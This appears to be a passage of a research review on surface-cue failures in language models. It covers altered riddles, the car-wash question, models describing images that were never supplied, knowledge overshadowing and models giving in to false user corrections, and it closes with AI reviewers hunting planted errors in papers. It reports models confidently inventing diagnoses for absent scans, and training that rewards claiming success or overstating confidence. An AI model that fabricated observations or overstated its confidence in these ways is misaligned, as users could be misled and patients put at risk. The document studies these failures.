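| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Praise that follows the user's own preference, uneven "random" numbers, model judges favouring their own output |

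The *reversal curse* is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to learn that B is A. A two-hop question requires two facts, such as who wrote a play and which college that person attended. Failures to find a single fact when reading have mostly gone, while failures to combine facts remain in a weaker form. Five of the nine findings about reasoning no longer hold, and some expired very quickly. Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news article on the study, that models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers first described the problem.

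The classes describe a trend across many models, so a finding can be classed as expired while some models still show it strongly. The retest also reuses the original questions, so an expired finding might still hold on altered ones. For example, the number of r's in "strawberry" is probably now among the most discussed spelling facts on the internet, and a model can learn the answer without getting better at counting letters.

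Even so, the study is a good reason to attach a model and a date to every result. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) notes that a score reported for GPT-4o in September 2024 stays true, but may not if it is reported for "large language models". Turner (2026), in a blog post also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes an April 2026 journal article that reported doctoral students outperforming generative AI on several kinds of exam question, although all of the AI answers came from GPT-4o. The experiments below mostly use models from 2025 and the first half of 2026, which are newer than GPT-4o but already older than some of those in Queen and Zou's retest.

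### Riddles without the trick

A well-known riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The traditional answer is that Friday is his horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which leaves nothing to explain, since three days after Friday is Monday. They altered 30 riddles in this way, keeping the structure and length of each. In another, a horse on a 5-metre rope reaches food that is 15 metres away in the original and 3 metres away in the altered version.

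A model that responds to the form of the question will treat both versions as trick questions. The researchers asked nine models each of the 60 questions ten times, requesting one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also asked 100 adults at Princeton University six of the questions each.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 34.2 points |
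| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% | −30.0 points |

The difference between the models' scores on real and altered riddles is a cue gap. The riddle form is the cue, and it suggests a trick answer. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models invented a trick that the question did not need. People have the opposite gap because they tend to take questions literally, which fails on real riddles.

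All nine models did worse on the altered riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drops. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest, and its accuracy across both kinds of question was 91%. It answered most of the altered riddles literally, while every other model treated more than a third of them as trick questions.

Memorisation seems to explain part of the pattern. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). If better models simply memorised more riddles, memorisation should have predicted success on both versions.

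One objection is that the models behave sensibly, since nearly every text of this form on the internet is a real riddle and looking for a trick is a good bet. Fascendini and colleagues reply that what we call the behavior makes no difference, because either way the models do not check whether the question needs a trick. Surface cues by definition usually work, so a good bet can still be surface matching. The reply is fair for questions like the cowboy's, where the literal answer takes one step of arithmetic.

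The comparison with people is less reliable. Each person answered three real and three altered riddles in one sitting, so someone who had just seen an obviously trivial question had reason to expect another. The models received each question in a separate conversation. They also had to answer without extended thinking, in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before replying. The study therefore shows how these models perform when they answer quickly, and some might have detected the missing trick if they had reasoned through the question first.

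### Should I walk or drive to the car wash?

In February 2026 people on social media shared a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. The four chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. The company Opper AI then tested 53 models on the question, and only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

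Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that even the correct answer, "drive", is weak evidence of good reasoning, because a model may treat driving as the safe answer to such questions without registering that the car must be at the car wash. They therefore ask the question again with that constraint removed, for example by making the purpose of the trip to buy a gift card there. A model that understood the first question should now say "walk".

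They first studied seven open models, whose output probabilities they could read directly. They moved the car wash to 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres and computed

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive),

which is positive when the model prefers walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the need to bring the car decided the matter, *s* would be negative at every distance and distance would hardly affect it. Instead, *s* fell with distance along a curve of nearly the same shape for both trips. The errand at the car wash only moved the whole curve down, by between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. In six of the seven models this was too little to outweigh the preference for walking short distances, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

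The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance, but its curve had the same shape. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, it only slightly preferred walking (*s* = 0.9), so a downward shift of 2.5 was enough to make it favour driving. A falling curve is not in itself a mistake, since a person might also feel surer about driving 10 kilometres than 50 metres. But this model's correct answer depended on its weak preference for walking, and a test using only the car-wash question would have overstated the model's ability.

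To see how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts with other cues, such as a low price, and other constraints, such as a shop that does not offer the service. They tested 14 models. On the prompts where a constraint applied, average accuracy was 84.2%. Accuracy was only 61.5% when an object had to be at the destination, as at the car wash, compared with 82–93% for the other kinds of constraint. Nineteen of the scenarios had strong, medium and weak versions of the same cue, and accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the cue weakened. The constraint was the same in all three versions, so this is fairly direct evidence that the cue caused some of the errors.

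The most careful part of the study is a set of 100 paired scenarios called CORE-100. Within each pair, a small edit to one fact reverses the right choice. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, turns an object too heavy to carry into one that a person can take on foot. Human raters had to agree on the right choice for both versions before a pair could enter the test. Li and colleagues then measured how often a model chose the constrained option (such as driving) when the constraint applied, *p*<sub>A</sub>, and when it did not, *p*<sub>R</sub>. The difference is the model's *selectivity*:

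*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>.

A model that always says "drive" gets *p*<sub>A</sub> = 1 and *p*<sub>R</sub> = 1, so its selectivity is zero.

| Model | Constrained option when needed | Constrained option when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
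| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 |

An ordinary benchmark would report only the first column, where Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first with a perfect score. It ranks fourth by selectivity because it also chose the constrained option in 18% of the cases that did not call for it. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the same ratings determined which pairs to include, but nine of the ten models still score below them.

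These results also complicate the story of the car wash, because across the whole test the models avoided the obvious cue too often. They chose correctly 61–88% of the time in scenarios without a constraint, where the obvious cue is right, and 80–100% of the time in scenarios with a constraint, where it is wrong. All ten models have a negative cue gap. The pattern resembles the riddle result, where models found tricks in questions that had none. Perhaps they learned in training that questions of this form usually hide a catch, and discussion of the viral question may have added to this.

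The original failure still occurs, however. When some object had to be at the destination, the models overall chose the constrained option only 73% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so only 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" 46% of the time on average.

Instructions to think harder barely helped. Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction reliably increased selectivity, by 0.041. Another instruction told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was missing. This made DeepSeek R1 choose the constrained option 31 percentage points more often when nothing required it, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.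 Its accuracy on the scenarios with a constraint hardly changed, so testing only those scenarios would not have revealed the harm.

Selectivity rules out a fixed preference for one answer, but not every surface cue. The word "couch" may make driving more probable because texts about moving couches often mention vans. A model could then answer correctly for both "couch" and "lamp" without working out what a person can carry. Li and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour for reasons like this. The test also makes models choose between two fixed options, whereas a model writing a longer answer might mention the problem unprompted.

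The errors on CORE-100 do not look random. Li and colleagues asked each question seven times, and a model's most common answers got both versions of a pair backwards in only one case across all ten models. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constrained option unnecessarily in 18% of its answers, and this was its most common answer in 19 of the 100 scenarios, so a majority vote over several answers would not have reduced these errors.

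### Do these models understand what they read?

Researchers draw different conclusions from failures like these. Some think models only associate words with one another. Others think models form abstractions based on meaning but do not always use them. A third group accepts that models match patterns and argues that people do too.

The answer depends partly on what "understand" means. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) separate shallow understanding, which draws only on how people use words, from deep understanding, which builds a mental model of the situation that the words describe. They argue that different parts of the human brain handle the two. The brain's language areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog, so those areas do not seem to check whether a sentence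 makes sense in the world. Early language models such as GPT-2 are their clearest example of a system with only shallow understanding. They are more cautious about larger models, because some of these develop separate internal components for language and for other kinds of thinking, much as brains do. They also note that researchers have not agreed on how to measure depth of understanding from behaviour, in people or machines. Researchers can still work out what each position predicts and look for cases where the predictions differ.

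If models only associate words, they should keep giving the familiar answer when a question's meaning changes but its form doesn't. They should also fail when a task rewards an output unlike anything in their training data. On the riddles, most of the models tested fit the first prediction, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Fascendini and colleagues take their results to mean that models have learned what riddles look like but not what makes a question need a creative answer.

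In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the second prediction. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, and many people now use it for the view that a language model can only recombine surface patterns. Zimmerman and colleagues described invented languages to several models in ordinary English, without sample sentences. The languages had rules that are rare or unknown in real ones, so following them often meant writing something statistically improbable in ordinary text.

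The rules came in three families, each of which set meaning against surface statistics differently:

- One checked whether a model used a feature because the prompt told it to, or merely because the prompt mentioned it.
- Another set the usual tendency to keep to related meanings against an instruction to depart from it.
- The third asked for translations that preserve the relations between words while changing their form completely.

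The models were GPT-4o, the open models OLMo and Llama (a base model), and Qwen with and without written-out reasoning. Each produced 50 outputs per rule. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and usually by most of them. Some translations matched the answer key exactly.

Nobody had written in these languages before, so it is hard to see how a model could match the key by knowing which words tend to occur together. That is enough to refute the strong claim that models can do nothing else. Zimmerman and colleagues claim no more than this, calling their result an existence proof, and they found that familiar phrasing still strongly influenced the output. A model can therefore follow an unfamiliar rule in one task and still invent a trick for the cowboy in the next.

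The third position instead predicts that people and models will find the same questions hard, and that logically irrelevant details will affect both. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday scenarios. One item reads: "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets ___." The options are "warmer" and "colder", and "colder" is right because the soup is not on the stove. People and models both often chose "warmer", though both did well when the soup was on the stove.

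People also did better on questions about compass directions when the landmark was a city (64%) than when it was a painting (58%), although the geometry is the same. Their overall accuracy was 71%. When a second group of 70 people were retested on questions they had got wrong, they tended to make the same mistakes, and some defended them, so the errors were not just lapses of attention.

The moderately sized open model gemma-4-12b matched human behaviour most closely. Its preference for the right answer correlated with human accuracy at 0.89 across question categories, and simple measures of how common the wording was did not account for the similarity. Studdiford and Lupyan then found some neurons inside models that respond to the particular content of a scenario, such as soup or a painting, and others that respond to its abstract structure. Disturbing the content-sensitive neurons reduced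 the match with people more, which they take as evidence that the models resemble people because they match patterns.

The resemblance is weaker in the strongest models, though. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, both well above the human average, and their answers were less like people's than those of gemma-4-12b, which scored 61%. Current leading models thus seem to avoid some of the human-like mistakes that earlier or smaller models made. The neuron experiments also cannot show that people's errors have the same cause, since no one can disturb the corresponding parts of a human brain in this way.

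Other results are mixed. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. People got 84.6% right on problems that at least three quarters of the models solved, but only 48.7% on those that at least three quarters failed. The paper treats this as evidence against simple memorisation, because a model that had memorised the problems should have solved nearly all of them. That seems right, but it does not show that the models reasoned their way to the answers, because people and models would also fail on the same problems if they used the same shortcuts.

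The riddles are an obvious counterexample to a general resemblance between people and models, because the two failed in opposite directions. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of psychology experiments repeated on models, contains another. Given the numbers 15, 39 and 35, participants had to say whether 41 was likely to belong to the same set. Two of the 11 people said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 all said yes in each of ten runs, because all the numbers were odd. People seem to weigh that rule against how close the numbers are to each other, while the models seem to adopt the first short rule that fits. The example is one of several picked because models and people disagreed, so it does not show how often they disagree. But it is some evidence against the idea that models rely on loose similarity, since they applied an abstract rule more rigidly than people did.

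Studdiford and Lupyan could answer that models and people match patterns in the same way but have learned different patterns, since models are trained on far more riddles than any person has read. This may well be true, but it makes their position much harder to test, because both similar and different errors would support it.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "pattern". Zimmerman and colleagues remark that if patterns at any level of abstraction count, then everything their models did was pattern matching. Surface-pattern matching is narrower, since it relies on surface cues or a familiar template. A person or model that chooses "warmer" because someone has turned on a stove is clearly doing this, while one that applies the rules of an invented language is not. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that models may often lack control over which kind of pattern guides the output, more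 than they lack knowledge. On this view, the models that answered the cowboy question with an invented trick could count three days from Friday, but the form of the question steered them away from simply counting.

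## When does surface matching cause a hallucination?

Surface matching causes a hallucination when a cue leads the model to state something that is false or that the source text does not support. For example, a model that explains the altered cowboy riddle by saying that the horse's name is Monday has invented a fact. Surface matching can also produce a wrong answer that is not a hallucination. A model that advises walking to the car wash gives bad advice without necessarily stating anything false.

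### Familiar statements

Suppose a passage says only that Marie Curie visited Warsaw, and a model has to judge whether the passage supports the statement "Curie was born in Warsaw". The statement is common in training data, but the passage doesn't support it. If the model answers "yes", it makes a false claim about the passage, so the answer is a hallucination even though Curie was born in Warsaw.

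Nick McKenna and colleagues showed in 2023 that familiar statements misled models. They gave LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B pairs of short statements and asked whether the first entailed the second. They then replaced the verb phrase in the first statement with a random one, which made "no" the right answer in nearly every case. The models wrongly answered "yes" about twice as often when the second statement was one they would affirm from memory. In another experiment, the researchers replaced only the names in the statements with others of the same kind. The inferences were still valid, but the models recognised fewer of them, probably because the statements no longer matched familiar facts.

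McKenna and colleagues also found that the models were biased towards common words. General words tend to be more frequent than specific ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one. For example, someone who strolled to the shop also went to the shop. More common words in the second statement are therefore a fair sign of entailment, but the models tended to predict entailment from them whether or not the second statement followed from the first.

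These models are several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. But anyone who uses a model to check citations should test for the bias, because the most frequently cited claims are also the most familiar.

### Common facts that displace rarer ones

A model that has learned the right fact may still produce a more common one that shares words with the question. Yuji Zhang and colleagues named this *knowledge overshadowing*. In their example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un. "North Korea" appears with the country's leader so often in training data that this association outweighs the word "singer".

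In a 2025 paper, researchers trained models on data in which one association was more frequent than a competing one, and measured how often the frequent one displaced the other. The error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, so going from 2:1 to 20:1 added about as many errors as going from 20:1 to 200:1. The error rate also rose with the logarithm of the model's size, which suggests that larger models will still have the problem.

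Overshadowed facts differ from the rare facts in Kalai and colleagues' argument, which a model has hardly had a chance to learn. An overshadowed fact is available to the model, and a question that puts more weight on the neglected word may bring it out. Zhang and colleagues used the same idea to reduce the errors, choosing tokens with a method that amplifies the influence of the overshadowed part of the prompt.

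### Learned knowledge against the source text

In 2021 Shayne Longpre and colleagues took passages that each answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. A model that relied on the passage would give the new name, but the models they tested often gave the original. The HalluLens question about a document that places the Olympics on Mars has the same design, and a model answering from memory would say "Paris".

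Later models follow the text more readily. In 2024 Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou gave six models, including GPT-4o, passages in which they had altered a fact by varying amounts. The models abandoned their own correct answer for the altered one more than 60% of the time, but less often as the altered fact became less plausible. Resisting implausible claims is sensible if the passage is wrong. But when a passage correctly reports something surprising, such as a trial in which a standard drug did worse than a placebo, the model is more likely to give the answer it learned in training instead of the finding the reader needs.

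A model can still disagree with the passage without hallucinating, provided it reports correctly what the passage says.

Text in the prompt can also override knowledge the model should have kept, as when someone plants a false detail in a clinical prompt. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested this with false corrections in conversation. They first checked that a model could correctly answer two wordings of the same factual question. A simulated user then argued for one false answer in up to four messages, first contradicting the model and finally appealing to an authority. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, accepted the false answer on 300 of the 313 questions it had answered correctly. The larger Qwen 3.5 9B did so on 159 of 287.

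Models that accepted a false answer did not always keep giving it. When Dutta and colleagues asked again in the same conversation, Llama gave the right answer in only 24 of its 300 cases, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in all 62 of its cases. The two models would have scored about the same on a test that stopped at the first wrong answer, since both had accepted the false answer on more than 90% of the questions.

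### Answers about images that nobody supplied

A question such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" usually comes with an X-ray, so its form is a good cue that there is something to describe. A model that relies on this cue will describe a fracture even if the upload failed.

OpenAI tested this by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that the earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI suggests that training can teach reasoning models to claim success or overstate their confidence, because those answers earn a high reward. This is close to Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing, except that here the model is missing the chart it was asked about rather than a fact.

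The improvement did not last. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave results for two newer models on CharXiv without images, separating prompts with strict rules about the output, such as "Only output an integer", from more lenient ones:

| Model | Strict output rules | Lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

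The strict rules did not change GPT-5.1's failure rate but raised GPT-5.2's by almost 35 points. OpenAI explains that the model prioritized following the format over abstaining. Some of these failures are partly due to the prompt, since a model allowed to output only an integer cannot report a missing chart without breaking the rules. That does not explain the 54% failure rate under the lenient rules. OpenAI does not state in the card whether the two sets of prompts asked the same questions, so the gap may also reflect differences between the questions.

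In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested models from several companies on 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from brain scans to licence plates, without attaching any images. They use "mirage" for an answer that describes a nonexistent image without expressing doubt. (Mills and Angell use "AI mirage" for an illusion on the user's side.) Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave such answers more than 60% of the time on average. When asked what celestial object an image showed, one model described Saturn's rings, another the polar ice cap on Mars, and a third the craters of the Moon. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a nonexistent crowd photograph.

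Asadi and colleagues define hallucinations as invented details within a valid setting, and mirages as cases where the model invents the setting too. Under the broader definition used here, a mirage is still a hallucination, because the model presents something that no source supports as an observation.

Asadi and colleagues used fairly crude scoring. GPT-5 judged each response only on whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and everything else counted as a mirage, whether it was one word or a page of invented radiology. But they also changed the cue directly, by putting "Number of attachments: 1" before the question. Without this line, the companies' public chat applications had lower mirage rates than the same companies' models had through their programming interfaces. With it, most of this advantage disappeared, and the rates through the programming interfaces rose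 sharply too. A general instruction to rely on the visual evidence also raised the rates for nearly all the models, even though a careful reader would take it as a reason to check for an image.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a skin mole, heart tracing, brain scan, chest X-ray and tissue slide, 200 times each, again stating that there was one attachment when there was none. The model named a disease more often than it answered "normal", though "normal" was among its most common answers. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an image fails to upload in a hospital's software, the resulting report could trigger an emergency response.

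Developers may also test for this failure with missing documents in mind. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts in which an attachment is absent or a placeholder is unfilled. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 both handled more than 90% of such prompts honestly. A program that processes thousands of files without supervision could still produce many failures.

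### Right answers without the image

A mirage is hard to notice when the wording of the question is enough to produce the right answer. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six collections of image and video questions, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. One collection, MMMU-Pro, had already been filtered to remove questions that text-only models could answer, yet GPT-5.1 still got 829 of the 1,730 questions (48%) right without images, compared with 76% with them.

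The researchers then trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored every leading model they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. As with the SNLI classifier that never saw the captions, this does not show that the leading models used the same cues.

A further experiment suggests that models depend on cues in the wording of questions about images. Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without images. In MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, this left 240 of 1,042 questions. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full set and 15.4% on the remaining questions. The two Gemini models fell from over 60% to 22–23%. Random guessing among five options would score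 20%. The deletion removes questions the models guessed by luck as well as those whose wording gave away the answer, so the wording of the remaining questions tends to point to a wrong answer. The low scores are consistent with the wording often outweighing the image, although the answers to the remaining questions may also be harder to see in the images.

Asadi and colleagues think that models work differently when they treat an image as present. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when the image was left out without comment. In 23 of the 30 subjects on MMMU-Pro, it scored lower when asked to guess, and in five it scored higher. The researchers infer that when the model isn't told the image is missing, it can exploit hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when guessing. However, the guessing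 prompt also told the model to answer from its knowledge and write out its reason, so the lower scores could reflect either a separate way of working or an ordinary effect of different instructions.

### Why training leaves room for this

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to what the usual training rewards. Let *Q* be a question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. The lowest loss that a model can reach by reading only the question exceeds the lowest loss it can reach with the image by

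*H*(*A*|*Q*) − *H*(*A*|*Q*,*V*) = *I*(*A*;*V*|*Q*),

where *H* measures uncertainty about the answer and *I* is the information that the image adds. If a yes-or-no question gives no hint and the image settles it, this is 1 bit. If the wording already makes one answer 90% likely, it is only 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08. Training then gains very little by making the model look.

The second part of their explanation is that ordinary training examples never have a missing or unrelated image, so training doesn't determine how the model should respond in those cases. Ahmed and colleagues assume that it answers as if it had the most probable image for the question. People tend to take and share medical images when they suspect a problem, so this assumption would fit the excess of diseases among Gemini's diagnoses.

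To test the idea, they paired each question separately with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind, and an image from a different field. They trained ten open models, some more than once, to answer in the first case and decline in the other three. On 1,000 new questions, the share of mirages among the three invalid cases fell from 45.0–88.2% before training to 2.9–18.1% after the full training. The models stopped answering questions paired with black images. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray.

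This supports the second part of the explanation better than the first. When the researchers trained a model only to tell correct images from incorrect ones, using the measure on which their main proof depends, the mirage rate hardly changed. The improvement came from the examples with blank and wrong images, not from generic training in refusal. However, over four training runs of one model, these examples also led it to wrongly decline between 3.5% and 25.0% of questions whose image was correct.

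### Guesses that need no cue

Surface matching doesn't explain the birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 invented for Adam Kalai, because nothing in the question pointed to one date over another. Recent models still guess. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

When a cue causes an error, the wrong answer tends to be predictable, as with Kim Jong Un in the question about the singer and "Paris" in the question about the document. A guess is not predictable in this way, although it will usually be of the right type, such as a date.

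Mirages combine the two. The form of the question leads the model to answer but does not fully determine what it says, since Saturn, Mars and the Moon cannot all have been the answer that the wording favoured. Anyone who claims that a cue caused a mirage should therefore specify whether it caused the decision to answer or the content of the answer. The experiment with "Number of attachments: 1" is good evidence that the cue caused the decision to answer, but it provides almost no evidence about what caused the content.

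### How to show that a cue caused the error

Return to the note that reads "No history of diabetes; father had diabetes", and suppose that a model summarises it 100 times and writes "known diabetic" in 12 summaries. The repeated word may be to blame. A researcher can replace its second occurrence, giving "No history of diabetes; father had the disease", which means the same. If only one of 100 new summaries contains the error, the repetition probably contributed to it. The researcher should also make an equally small edit that keeps both occurrences, such as "No previous history of diabetes; father had diabetes". If that cuts the errors just as much, the model is sensitive to the exact wording in general, and the repeated word has no special role. (The numbers are invented.)

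The wrong answers should also be the ones the cue predicts, as they were in Jia and Liang's test with distracting sentences. And the model must be able to give the right answer when the cue is absent, or the error may come from missing knowledge. Dutta and colleagues met this second condition by requiring two correct answers before they applied any pressure.

Their follow-up tests show how easily a cause can be misidentified. They saved each conversation at the point where the model first accepted the false answer, then edited copies of it and asked the same final question with the same random seed. With the whole conversation in place, Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases. When only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement came before the final question, it answered correctly in 42. The earlier conversation clearly did harm in this model, but the same contrast was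 too weak to be reliable in the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

Removing the user's false claims did not reliably undo the error. In a related comparison, the researchers removed all the pressure and kept the opening exchange, in which Llama had answered correctly. Llama then answered the final question correctly in only 23 of 46 cases. It may have disregarded its own correct answer because the final question told it to disregard any prior claims.

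Wording and order also mattered. Qwen 3.5 4B accepted false answers 27.3 percentage points more often when the pressure came in successive messages than when it came all at once near the end, with the same number of chances to respond in both cases. Twelve independently written versions of one pressure message also differed substantially in effect, so a researcher who tests only one phrasing may measure the effect of that phrasing more than the effect of the cue.

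In 2025, Yiyou Sun and colleagues proposed a more systematic search. They keep a few words of the prompt in their original order, randomise the text around them many times, and record how often the same hallucination appears. If it keeps appearing in otherwise unrelated contexts, those words are probably responsible. Unlike the edited diabetes note, this method can find a cue that nobody suspected.

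A model's output alone cannot show whether it used an image, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels answers given with the image by comparing them with the model's answers without it. The label is only a proxy. A model that reports pneumonia both with and without an X-ray may have ignored the X-ray, or it may have correctly seen pneumonia in it. Replacing the X-ray with one of healthy lungs would help separate these cases, because a model that still reports pneumonia is not basing its answer on what the image shows.

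## Can models find the faults in scientific papers and engineering requirements?

A *model judge* is a language model that people use to score a text, review it or find its faults. Peer review, in which experts check a paper before publication, is an obvious use because submissions have outgrown the supply of experts. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI conference ICLR had 1,013 submissions in 2018 and 19,619 for 2026. Another conference, AAAI, added model-written reviews to the human ones for its 2026 meeting, according to *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025). But a model can follow the familiar form of a review with remarks that suit almost any paper, such as a request for more baselines, so a plausible review is poor evidence that the model checked anything.

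### Planting a known error

To measure a judge, researchers need to know which faults a text contains. They usually take a text that they believe is sound, plant an error in a copy, and ask the judge to review the copy. They then compare its comments with their record of the change:

detection rate = planted errors found / planted errors.

A judge could score 100% by objecting to every sentence, so researchers also need to know how it treats sound material:

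false-alarm rate = sound items wrongly flagged / sound items.

The false-alarm rate, the share of sound statements that are wrongly flagged, can be calculated for a numbered list of requirements. It is harder to calculate for a paper, because nobody can say how many sound statements a paper contains. Studies of papers therefore tend to report *precision*, the share of flags that are right, or the share that are wrong. These figures can differ greatly from the false-alarm rate. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 statements, 10 of them false, and flags 8 of the false ones and 10 of the true ones. Its false-alarm rate is 10/990, or about 1%, but 10 of its 18 flags are wrong.

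The original paper may also contain real errors. A judge that reports one of these instead of the planted error has done something useful, but its detection rate falls. Researchers reduce this problem by starting from peer-reviewed papers, though many of those contain mistakes too.

### How many planted errors do models find?

Xi and colleagues planted errors in papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, rewrote passages so that one of a paper's main claims no longer held, and filters removed edits that were trivial or too easy to spot. This left 713 pairs of a paper and an error. Five models then ranked the passages they judged most likely to contain an error. The table shows how often the planted error was in the first three or first ten passages.

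| Model | Within 3 guesses | Within 10 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

The models' scores are fairly close with three guesses. Allowing ten guesses roughly doubles the scores of GPT-5 and DeepSeek Reasoner but adds less than 10 points for each of the others. The score does not penalise wrong guesses, so someone using GPT-5 this way would have to read ten passages per paper and would still miss the planted error six times in ten.

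Newer models did better on a test with different errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, took 15 astrophysics papers from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning papers from one day in July. They planted up to 12 errors in each paper, spread over three copies. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as consistency, and each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. In one blatant case, an abstract mentioned 140 dwarf galaxies when the paper had studied 14. In another, a cited upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays became a lower limit. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so the total was 357.

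Twelve reviewer systems read the papers. Some received only a one-sentence request for a referee report, and others received detailed instructions on what to check.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
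| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

With the same short request, the choice of model changed the detection rate by 49 points in astrophysics and 53 in machine learning. All three were leading commercial models of spring 2026, so a journal that says only that it uses "AI review" tells its authors very little about how many faults the review is likely to find. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model, found almost no faults even in its own field. Its developers had trained it on about 79,000 conference reviews, and most reviews contain far more opinion than error-checking.

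Zubeldia and colleagues developed both Skepthical and the benchmark, and the detailed instructions came from Skepthical. They froze the system the day before the astrophysics papers appeared, so they could not have tuned it to those papers. Skepthical uses models from three companies and makes many more calls than a single model. With a shorter version of the instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 68.9% in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, which is not significantly different from Skepthical's results.

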